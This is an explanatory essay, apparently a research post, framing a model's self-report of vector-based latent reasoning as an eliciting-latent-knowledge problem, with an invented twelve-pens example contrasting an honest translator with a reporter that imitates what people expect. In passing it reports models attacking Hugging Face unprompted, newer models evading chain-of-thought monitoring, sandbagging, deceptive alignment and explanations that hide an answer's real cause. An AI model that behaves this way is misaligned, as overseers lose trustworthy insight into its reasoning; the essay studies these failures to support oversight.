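# Self-report of latent reasoning as a case of the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem

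## Latent reasoning and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a language model carries out in hidden vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, without writing it down in words. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including where people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, posed the ELK problem in December 2021 with a thought experiment about a diamond and a security camera. One simple proposal is to let a model reason in vectors and then have it describe that reasoning in words, in what is called a self-report. This proposal runs into the ELK problem because people most need self-reports on problems where they don't know what a good one looks like, and they can't train a model to give good self-reports on those problems.

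### Chain of thought

A language model turns each token of its input, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. The last vector the top layer produces is the hidden state. The model uses the hidden state to predict one more token, adds that token to the end of the input, and repeats the process. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (April 2025) gives a good plain account of this cycle.

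A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, and researchers call that limit the model's depth. Models get past it by writing down intermediate results and taking them back in as input for the next step, which Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, gives the example of asking a model for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model may write out an attempt with 5 and 5, find that the product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and reads back as it goes, is called its chain of thought.

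Chain of thought makes models much more accurate, and it also produces text that people can read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity for AI safety, because a monitor can search the text for signs that a system intends to misbehave. They also called the opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider it when making design decisions. After several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, the models' chains of thought were among the few things that let investigators work out what had happened.

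A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record, and it can give a tidy account of steps the model never took. But in an ordinary model, the text constrains the reasoning in a way that no description written afterwards does. Everything the model works from at its fiftieth token is determined by the prompt and the forty-nine tokens it has already written, so anyone with the prompt, the text and a copy of the model can recompute the rest. Reasoning too long for a single forward pass has to go through the text in some form, even if the text describes it badly.

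### Two ways of reasoning without words

Coconut, whose name is short for "chain of continuous thought", cuts the words out directly. Shibo Hao and colleagues built it at Meta and released it in December 2024, starting from GPT-2, an early and small OpenAI model. They removed the step in which the hidden state becomes a token and fed the hidden state straight back in as the next input. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the loop like this, where *x* is the question, *E(x)* its embeddings and *F* the transformer, the stack of layers described above:

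$$h_t = F\big(E(x),\, e_1, \dots, e_t\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

At the start (*t* = 0), the model runs only the question through its layers and keeps the vector at the last position, *h*₀. The function *g*, which either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a small learned adjustment, turns *h*₀ into the next input, *e*₁. The model then runs on the question plus *e*₁ to get *h*₁, and so on. Each *h* is a latent thought, a hidden vector that takes the place of a written step. After a fixed number of rounds, the model goes back to producing tokens and writes its answer.

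Latent reasoning is attractive partly because a hidden state can hold more information than a written token. GPT-2 chooses each token from a list of about 50,000, so a token can carry at most about 16 bits (log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6). A hidden state in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, which gives it room for 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, though the model may not use all of it. On one test of logical reasoning, Coconut matched the 98.8% accuracy of a GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning, with about a tenth as many tokens. On elementary maths problems it did worse, scoring 34% against 43%.

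Latent thoughts also don't always contribute to a model's accuracy. Aswal and colleagues trained their own copies of Coconut and deleted the latent thoughts at test time. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. On puzzles that require following links through a graph, it barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model could solve those puzzles without its latent thoughts.

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, still writes one token at a time but runs some of its layers several times before producing each one. Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland built one with eight layers. The first two run once, the middle four form a repeatable block, and the last two run once and predict the token. With 25 passes through the block, the model is 2 + (25 × 4) + 2 = 104 layers deep but stores the weights of only eight. It can stop looping early when further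 passes no longer change much, and it learned to use more passes on some kinds of problem than on others. Other designs fix the number of passes. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs every token through the same 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times.

As Raschka points out, a looped model can still write a chain of thought, and looping gives it more computation before each token. This is easy to miss because the Maryland team put "latent reasoning" in its paper's title. The passes are also partly readable. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) decodes the state after an early pass into a prediction of the next token and compares it with the prediction after the last pass. Using this comparison raised one Ouro model's score on a mathematics competition from 61.88% to 73.33%. But the early pass gives only a rough prediction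 of the next token, which doesn't lay out any reasoning steps the model took to reach it.

The two designs hide different amounts. A reader of Coconut's output sees a question, a few vectors in place of the written reasoning, and then an answer. A reader of a looped transformer's output may see a full chain of thought but can't tell how much reasoning happened between words. The same is true of ordinary models, since every model does some hidden computation before each word. Looping adds more of it, and the more a model does, the less it has to write down.

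### The dispute over Astra

This became a public argument on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, citing a person with knowledge of the project, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, the model it was about to release. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several of the experts in Kahn (2026), *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would copy the technique and push it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Since GPT-4 could not do much in a single step, Hashim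 takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's figure.

Astra still writes out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, describes monitors that read Astra's chain of thought both inside OpenAI and in the public product. It also reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models did. When OpenAI switched off written reasoning, Astra could do far more than its predecessors, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer with no room for written working. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute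 suggested that the length of task Astra can manage without writing had grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning in unrelated text.

The role of architecture in this is less settled than either side made it sound. Pachocki said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. In the system card, OpenAI made a narrower claim, that it was quite confident architecture did not explain Astra's increased ability to control what appears in its chain of thought. That claim is little evidence of how much Astra can do without a chain of thought. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among its authors, reported that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of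 text in the first stage of training. The perplexity finding matters because every developer wants lower perplexity, whether or not its model is looped. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence for the same link and noted that architecture can add to the effect.

The models released since GPT-6 Astra show no sign of reversing the trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists among the highlights of its system card that it evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. On 20 November, *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced a looped transformer that runs its middle layers three times for every token. Anyone can download that model, so outside researchers no longer have to guess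 how it is built.

### The diamond and the camera

If models write down less of their reasoning, the obvious remedy is to ask them about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of a vault to describe the problem with asking.

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and machinery that its owner can't operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault carries out those actions. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge them. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted video scores best.

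Most of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner has to judge them by the predicted video. Some sequences keep the thief out. Others let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on the pedestal. Both kinds produce similar videos and scores, so the owner can't use the score to pick a sequence that saves the diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras or more attentive people, but think a clever enough plan might still fool both. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

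They are hopeful because the predictor gets the video right. To predict correctly that a sabotaged camera will show a diamond, the predictor has to account for the sabotage somewhere in its computation, because the sabotage is why the diamond appears in the video. In that sense the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone. If the owner could ask it "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest answer, the owner could reject the plan on a "no" without having to understand it.

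*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the predictor as first working out what is going on and then turning the result into a video. To the first step it attaches a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions in words. The term also applies to any model, or part of a model, that answers questions in words about hidden states.

To train the reporter, the builders need questions whose answers people know, so they put a weak AI in charge of the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow from the video and the list of actions, and any attempts it makes to interfere with the camera are clumsy and easy to see. People can label these scenes confidently, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The builders hope it will keep answering truthfully about scenes that nobody can judge. They can't train it on those scenes directly, because a person fooled by the camera would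 label a stolen diamond as safe.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a trained reporter would honestly describe what is happening in a scene, since putting into words what the predictor has already computed may be the easiest way to get the labels right. They don't think anyone can count on this, because a reporter that translates the predictor's hidden states and one that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe can score equally well on every training scene.

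"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a coherent case in which that training would fail. One such case defeats the proposal, even if the case is unlikely. The SmartVault example therefore shows that training on easy questions might produce a reporter that misleads, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen with a real model.

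### The same problem in a latent reasoner

The parts of the vault carry over to a model that reasons in vectors, and most of them carry over easily.

| In the SmartVault | In latent reasoning |
|---|---|
| The predictor | The reasoner, the model whose hidden reasoning people want to know about |
| The camera image | The question and the answer, which anyone can see |
| The diamond | The hidden reasoning |
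| A sabotaged camera that still shows a diamond | An acceptable answer that the reasoner reached by a route people would object to |
| The reporter | A reporter for the reasoner's hidden states; in a self-report, the same model that did the reasoning |
| Scenes with a weak AI, which people can judge | Known-answer cases, problems for which people are confident what the right report is |

A latent reasoner is asked how many eggs are left if four boxes hold a dozen eggs each and five eggs break, and it answers 43. It may have multiplied and then subtracted, with the number 48 represented in one of its latent thoughts. Or it may have seen nearly the same problem in training and recalled the answer more or less whole. The output is 43 in both cases, just as the camera shows a diamond whether or not the diamond is still there. When asked how it got the answer, the model replies that it multiplied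 4 by 12 and subtracted 5. A person who had seen only the question and the answer would write the same explanation, so the reply may be true, but it would look the same if it were false.

Knowing how a model reasoned matters for detecting sandbagging, where a model does badly on a test on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A model that fails deliberately may give the same wrong answers as one that can't do the task. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes this as a weakness of monitors that see only what a model does, and suggests that chain of thought could help tell the two cases apart. If that reasoning moves into vectors, the visible answers are like the camera image in the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem, and whether the model was trying is like the diamond, whose presence the image can't confirm.

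The comparison is looser in one respect, because a question about hidden reasoning is about the model's own workings. Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond because its location is an ordinary fact about the outside world, and they say they are not asking what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". An owner who doubts the reporter can, in principle, look in the vault, whereas someone who doubts a self-report can inspect the model's internals but will find more vectors, which also have to be interpreted.

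Unlike the vault, latent reasoning has a large supply of candidate labels. Coconut's training starts from written reasoning and replaces it with latent thoughts in stages, so many of its problems already have a worked solution in words. These solutions could serve as answers to "how did you get there?", but they were written before the model learned to reason in latent thoughts, so they may not describe how it now reaches its answers.

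## Two reporters that fit the same training data

Christiano and colleagues show how a reporter could match every label without translating the hidden states. They describe how the SmartVault predictor makes its predictions, how the human labelers make their judgements, and how a reporter could use either process.

### Two models of the same vault

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the second depends directly on the first. Each node has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. A small net might have arrows from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet grass". Working backwards from wet grass to the probability that it rained is one kind of inference.

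The predictor's net has nodes for the planned actions, the footage so far and the future footage, with many others in between. One of these might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on some wire. To make a prediction, the predictor sets the actions and the footage so far to their known values, computes how likely each combination of values is for all the other nodes, and reads off the future footage. Any knowledge the predictor has of tampering would be in those probabilities.

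The people who write the labels have their own Bayes net, with different nodes. They see the actions and all of the footage, infer what probably happened, and answer each question using the relevant nodes.

A direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into the nodes people use and answers questions from the result. For example, a person might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate node for what is at each point in space. The translator can search the points until it finds the diamond, then check which of the person's three locations contains that point.

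A human simulator takes only the actions and the two stretches of footage from the predictor, reasons from them as the people would, and reports the conclusion. The direct translator instead gives the answer people should believe.

Christiano had already written the difference in symbols in a blog post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let *ω* be everything a person can observe, *s* a state of the world as the person would describe it, and *s′* a state as the AI represents it. *O(s)* is what someone would observe in state *s*, and *P* is the person's probability distribution over states. *O′* and *P′* are the AI's versions. The function *c* converts the AI's description of the world into the person's. For a question *q*, the two reporters compute:

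$$\text{translator}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

$$\text{simulator}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

Both end with the same step, Answer, which turns beliefs about the world into words. The translator gives Answer the AI's converted beliefs, and the simulator gives it the person's beliefs. If someone has hacked the camera and the AI can tell but the person can't, the translator reports the hack and the simulator describes the scene as real.

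The builders train the reporter only on known-answer cases, where the person can tell what happened. In those cases the person's beliefs about the question being asked agree with the AI's converted beliefs, so both formulas give the same answer. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, on every training example.

Many other rules fit any finite set of labels. Christiano and colleagues set aside silly ones, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary training methods to avoid them. They take the human simulator seriously because people produced the labels by watching the videos, so imitating those people is in a sense the most accurate way to reproduce the labels.

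Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would be messier than a predictor that only does inference in a Bayes net, and would mix many methods. But they doubt that the mess would make honest reporting easier, and they would find it strange if a training method worked on messy predictors but failed on the simple one.

### Twelve pens

Christiano and colleagues expect a model's reasoning to behave much like inference in a Bayes net, so the same argument should apply to reports of reasoning. The following example is invented.

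A latent reasoner is asked for the cost of twelve pens at 3 dollars each with 25% off, and it answers 27 dollars. The textbook method is to find the full price, 12 × 3 = 36, and then take off the discount, 36 × 0.75 = 27. This reasoner instead discounted a single pen, 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, and then multiplied, 2.25 × 12 = 27. The number 2.25 appears only in a latent thought, so nobody reading the answer sees it.

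The builders collect 1,000 problems like this one, write out the textbook solution to each, and train a reporter to give that solution when asked how the reasoner got its answer. The reasoner took the textbook route on 990 of the problems. On the other 10 it applied the discount first, but the labels for those problems also give the textbook solution. Each report that differs from its label counts as one error.

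A direct translator reads the intermediate number out of the latent thought. It matches the label on 990 problems and is marked wrong on the other 10, where it correctly reports 2.25. A human simulator writes the solution a person would expect from the question and the answer, so it matches every label. If the builders discover the 10 bad labels and remove those problems, both reporters match the labels on all of the remaining 990.

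The builders then use the reporter on 100 new problems that have no labels. The answers had leaked into the reasoner's training text, and the reasoner recalled them without doing any arithmetic. The table shows what each reporter would output for each group, using the numbers from the pens problem throughout.

| Problems | What the reasoner did | Label | Direct translator's report | Human simulator's report |
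|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 36, then 27 | 36, then 27 | 36, then 27 | 36, then 27 |
| 10 | 2.25, then 27 | 36, then 27 | 2.25, then 27 | 36, then 27 |
| 100 | Recalled 27 | None | Recalled 27 | 36, then 27 |

The translator reveals all 100 leaks and the simulator reveals none. A person reading the simulator's reports would see 100 correct solutions and might conclude that the reasoner was good at arithmetic. Adding these problems to the training set would make matters worse if the labellers didn't know about the leak, because they would write the textbook solution for each one. The translator would then have 110 errors out of 1,100, or 10%, while the simulator would still have none.

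The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of contest submissions, illustrates the difference between the reporters with two vaults that produce identical footage, only one of which still holds the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answer about both, so it is wrong about one of them. In the pens example, the equivalent would be two copies of the reasoner, only one of which had seen the leaked answer. Both would answer 27, and a human simulator would report the same multiplication for each.

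However, a reporter can read the hidden states without being a translator. The Alignment Research Center also describes a reporter that uses the predictor's hidden state as a source of randomness to choose among stories a person would find plausible. In the pens example, this reporter might give the 36 route or the 2.25 route depending on some irrelevant detail of the latent thoughts, so its reports would vary with the hidden state without describing it.

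Ordinary language models often leave out the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular option was correct. The option was always wrong. In three small models, the sentence made the model 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Eftekharizadeh then asked four models why they had chosen the option. Three of them attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

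This resembles the leaked answers, but it doesn't show that the models were acting as human simulators. Nobody had trained them as reporters, and a person reading the question could see the expert's opinion and suspect that it mattered. Eftekharizadeh also notes that the expert's opinion may still have influenced the computation behind an explanation that never mentions it.

### Errors in the labels

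The 10 bad labels in the pens example are an instance of a general problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains it with a questioner who marks a model's answers about superstitions, such as what happens when you break a mirror. If the questioner marks even one answer wrongly, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the marks, but the rule "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

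This only works for errors that a reporter could predict. If a labeller types 63 for 36 by accident, neither reporter will predict it, and both will be marked wrong. The labels on the 10 pens problems are systematically wrong because the labeller assumes the reasoner always multiplies before taking off the discount. A reporter that has learned how the labeller thinks can reproduce all 10 labels.

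Christiano and colleagues want labels clean enough that the training set would probably contain no such errors. The error rate would have to be well below 1 in 10,000 if 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, and around one in a billion if training took a billion. If errors occurred at random at the pens example's rate of 1 in 100, a set of 1,000 problems would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 90%.

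They suggest several ways to make errors rarer or less harmful. One is to penalise a report only when a person is sure that some alternative is better, instead of training the reporter to copy a label exactly. In the pens example, a person who knew only the question and the answer couldn't be sure that the 2.25 route was wrong, so the translator would no longer be penalised on the 10 problems. The simulator wouldn't be penalised either, so this change makes the two reporters score equally again but doesn't favour the translator.

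Other repairs focus on the labels. An AI critic could point out how a person's judgement might be mistaken, so that the person declines to label doubtful cases. The builders could also look for the few examples that most affect how the reporter answers disputed questions, and recheck or discard them.

Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as secondary because they see many promising ways to reduce them, and because the human simulator remains a threat even with perfect labels. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, put more weight on such errors. The errors look harder to dismiss for reports of reasoning. A labeller who watches the vault being robbed can usually label the scene correctly, but both routes through the pens problem end at 27, and nothing visible shows which one the reasoner took.

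But if the labeller had a tool that could read 2.25 in the latent thought, they could correct the 10 bad labels. The simulator would then have 10 errors and the translator none. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar improvement for the vault, in which a human operator tries to fool other people and then labels the scenes based on what the operator knows happened. These labels would penalise a reporter that only repeats what an observer would think.

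Their counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough person, who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of. It would get all of the operator's labels right but still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. The equivalent for the pens is a reporter that gives whatever answer a person with the tool would reach. It would be right except where the reasoner does something the tool can't detect. Better labels therefore reduce the number of cases a bad reporter gets wrong, but don't eliminate them.

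### Which reporter training would find

When the two reporters have the same loss, the loss does not favor either the translator or the simulator. Astral Codex Ten writes that with perfect labels the AI might as well "flip a coin", but training methods strongly favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this tendency inductive bias.

A simplified formula separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the bias. Let *E* be the number of errors a reporter makes in training, and let *B* be how strongly training is biased against it, measured in errors. Training prefers the reporter with the lower total, so it finds the translator when

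$$B_{\text{simulator}}-B_{\text{translator}}>E_{\text{translator}}-E_{\text{simulator}}$$

In the pens example, the right-hand side is 10 with the bad labels and 0 without them. If training is biased towards the translator by the equivalent of 15 errors, it will produce the translator even with the bad labels, whereas training biased towards the simulator will produce the simulator even with perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues likewise say that any method biased towards honest reporting would tolerate some imperfection in the data. Nobody can calculate *B* for a real network, so we need experiments to find out which way the bias goes.

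There is a good case that training favors the translator. A translator only has to state what the reasoner has already worked out, while a simulator has to reproduce how a person would think about the problem. In the pens example, a translator may only need to find one number in one latent thought. In an earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reported that many of the optimistic machine learning researchers he had spoken to expected some training strategy to produce models that honestly report their beliefs.

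Translation also requires the model to hold the relevant information, and there is evidence that models hold some that they don't always express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers have recovered information about what is true from models' internal states without labels. Neither finding shows that a reporter would learn to use this information, but both make translation look more achievable.

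We have most reason to expect a simulator when the model can already predict how people talk. Christiano warned in an earlier post that an AI that makes predictions about people can reuse that ability to guess what they would say, but may have to learn from scratch how to translate its own thoughts into language. This concern applies fairly strongly to latent reasoners built from language models. Coconut, for example, started from GPT-2, which had already learned to predict text written by people. A model trained on thousands of discount problems can probably write a textbook solution before anyone trains it as a reporter, while its latent thoughts may be new to it.

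Translation may also be difficult in itself. In the symbols above, a simulator needs *P* and *O*, the person's model of the world, but a translator needs the conversion *c*, which could be very complicated if the AI's concepts are far from human ones. One latent thought that holds 2.25 is easy to translate, but a calculation spread over many latent thoughts, mixed with other calculations and without any step that corresponds to a price, could take more work to translate than a textbook solution takes to imitate. Christiano thought this could make the simulator simpler than the translator, but he called his argument shaky and listed the possibility that *c* is simple among his hopes for solving the problem.

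Christiano and colleagues don't need to settle this, because one failing case is enough to defeat a proposal in their game. They use this strict standard because they worry that a method that works on systems about as capable as people could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and not enough time to find another. They also argue that simple worst cases are easier to study than the messy details of real models. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

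Someone deciding whether to rely on self-reports today might reasonably care more about what usually happens. The argument gives that person a reason to test a reporter on cases where the translator and the simulator would disagree, since both would score well on the training set. Another possible response is to add penalties designed to make training favour the translator.

### No intention to deceive

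A human simulator doesn't have to know the truth and decide to hide it. Christiano's earlier post calls the simulator's behaviour one case of an "instrumental policy", in which a model answers well only because that lowers its loss. He relates this to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. But he says the idea makes sense without any such plan, and that he often has in mind a model that simply aims for a low loss.

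In his post on mismatched world models, he argues that even that aim is unnecessary. Training may produce a simulator just because copying human inference takes less machinery than translation. Such a reporter could be a fixed procedure that takes a question and an answer and writes a plausible solution without checking what the reasoner did.

The 10 unusual pens problems make this easier to see. Nobody would object to a reasoner that discounts one pen before multiplying, so a reporter gains nothing by hiding that step. The simulator still reports the textbook route, because people expect it. It does the same with the leaked answers, where its report happens to conceal something people would want to know.

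For this reason, looking for signs of dishonest intent could miss a human simulator. Looking for false reports might also be slow to catch it, because its reports are true whenever the reasoner did what a person would expect, which is 99% of the time on the 1,000 labelled problems. An auditor who could somehow check 20 of those reports against what the reasoner did would find no errors about four times out of five.

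## Where the labels for reasoning reports come from

Checking a self-report, or training a model to give one, requires a label, which is a separate record of how the reasoner got its answer. Nobody can observe latent reasoning directly, so the label usually describes other reasoning, such as a solution written by a different model. The label is accurate only if the reasoner happened to work the same way.

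### Solutions from another model

The label is most often a written trace, a worked solution in words or equations. Coconut and several later latent reasoners learned arithmetic from the traces in GSM8k-Aug, a set of 385,000 school maths problems that researchers made by prompting GPT-4 to extend a much smaller set. Developers often remove the words from these traces and keep only the equations, such as 10 ÷ 5 = 2, then 2 × 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. These equations record how GPT-4 solved the problem.

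Coconut learns from the traces in stages. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, first trained it to write out whole solutions. They then replaced the first written step with latent thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. At stage *k*, the first *k* steps give way to *k* × *c* latent thoughts, and for arithmetic they set *c* to 2. The egg problem, whose solution has two steps, would go like this:

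| Stage | What the model works from | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question | 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 5 = 43, then the answer, 43 |
| 1 | The question and two latent thoughts | 48 − 5 = 43, then the answer, 43 |
| 2 | The question and four latent thoughts | The answer, 43 |
| 3 onwards | The question and six latent thoughts | The answer, 43 |

The loss counts errors only in the right-hand column. At stage 1 the model has to write 48 without having written the multiplication, so its latent thoughts need to contain 48 or something that leads to it. From stage 2 on it only has to write 43, and a model that reached 43 by another route would have the same loss. Hao and colleagues note that their objective pushes a latent thought to help predict what comes next, not to compress the step it replaced, and they see this as a chance for the model to find better representations than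 words. On arithmetic, 35 of the 50 passes through the training data were in the final stage, when no written steps were left.

The traces still matter a great deal. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut only in the final stage, it solved 14.4% of the test problems, slightly fewer than a model that answers straight away (16.5%). With the earlier stages included, it solved 34.1%. So the written steps help the model learn useful latent thoughts, but by the end of training nothing requires the latent thoughts to match those steps.

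*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later design from King's College London, uses the traces differently. It trains one network in two roles on each problem. As the teacher, the network reads the question and learns to write the solution and the answer. As the student, it reads the question, produces six latent thoughts and learns to give the answer. A third loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:".

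$$L=\alpha L_{\text{teacher}}+\beta L_{\text{student}}+\gamma L_{\text{KD}},\qquad L_{\text{KD}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\text{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}]-h^{l}_{\text{student}}\big|$$

Here *M* is the number of layers, and *h^l* is the hidden vector that layer *l* computes at the colon. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, so this loss updates the student to match the teacher without updating the teacher. The weights α, β and γ set how much each loss counts. Shen and colleagues also remove the last step from the training solutions. Otherwise the teacher could copy 43 from "48 − 5 = 43", and its hidden state at the colon might carry little of the earlier working. On GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of the test problems, almost as many as a GPT-2 that writes out its steps (44.1%).

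The third loss applies only after the latent thoughts end. It trains the student to end up in a state like the teacher's, but no loss specifies what the six latent thoughts should hold. Shen and colleagues think this freedom helps, because a student with no exact steps to imitate is less prone to memorising, and the GPT-2 version did beat the step-writing model on three other maths tests. But the freedom also makes the student's reasoning harder to label, because the written solution describes what the teacher did and is only a guess at what the student did.

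Written traces exist for any problem that a person or another model can solve in words, so builders can treat a huge number of problems as known-answer cases. But when the reasoner gets an answer wrong, a correct solution can't be the right report of its reasoning, and nobody can supply a trace for a problem that none of the trace writers can solve. Traces can also be wrong, as they were for the ten awkward pens problems.

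### A model that reports on its own latent thoughts

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), a system very close to the proposal of reasoning in vectors first and describing that reasoning afterwards. The same model does the reasoning and writes the report.

SELR runs the model twice. In the first run, the model reads the question, feeds its hidden state back in as Coconut does, usually six times for arithmetic, and then gives its answer. In the second run, it reads an instruction to write out the reasoning encoded in the vectors that follow, and then the latent thoughts from the first run. It doesn't see the question this time. Training uses one loss for each run:

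$$L_{\text{answer}}=-\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a\mid x,z)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{CoT}}=-\frac{1}{|r|}\log p(r\mid d,z)$$

In these formulas, *x* is the question, *z* the latent thoughts, *a* the correct answer, *d* the instruction to decode, and *r* the written trace. The bars count tokens, so each loss is an average per token. The answer loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The chain-of-thought (CoT) loss is low when the model can write the trace from its latent thoughts. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

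The best arithmetic version is first trained with exactly one latent thought for each written step. The model learns to decode one thought at a time into its step, and training picks each step twice as often as the one before it. A second phase fixes the number of latent thoughts at six and trains the model to produce the whole trace at once.

Hiding the question is a sensible precaution, because a model given the question could solve the problem again and write down that solution without using the latent thoughts. When the question is hidden, anything specific to the problem has to come through the latent thoughts. This blocks the most obvious human simulator, which works from the question and the answer. But the latent thoughts can carry a copy of the question's numbers, and a model that has those numbers might still work out a textbook solution in the second run. The CoT loss encourages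 this copying, since the trace contains the numbers and the model can only get them from the latent thoughts.

SELR solved 42.46% of the GSM8k test problems, using a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. Coconut, which Zhao and colleagues retrained on the same model, solved 30.83%. The same Llama solved 64.06% when it learned to write out its steps, using more than 150 tokens per problem, but only 10.31% when they cut it off after six tokens. They also built a version of SELR for questions about images, where the written trace contains a summary of the question, a caption for the image, and the reasoning. It averaged 63.72% accuracy across six tests, against 62.86% for the original model, and its average output fell from about 50 tokens to 16.

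To measure the quality of the reports on the image version, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how similar each part was to the written trace, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for nearly identical. One version of SELR averaged 4.30 for summaries, 3.27 for captions and 3.38 for reasoning. Heima, an earlier system that uses a separate and larger decoder model for each part, averaged 4.1, 2.7 and 3.2. SELR's lead was small on the reasoning part, which is closest to what people want from a self-report, and Heima scored slightly higher there on one measure of word overlap.

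All of these scores compare the report with the label, so a human simulator could do well on them too.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a test of faithfulness, meaning how well a report reflects the model's actual reasoning. GPT-4o scored how well the decoded text fitted the model's own final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take the gap as a sign that the reports reflect real reasoning. I'd expect faithful reports to produce a small gap, since faulty reasoning that leads to a wrong answer still fits that answer. A reporter that always writes the standard solution would produce a large gap, because that solution ends at the right answer.

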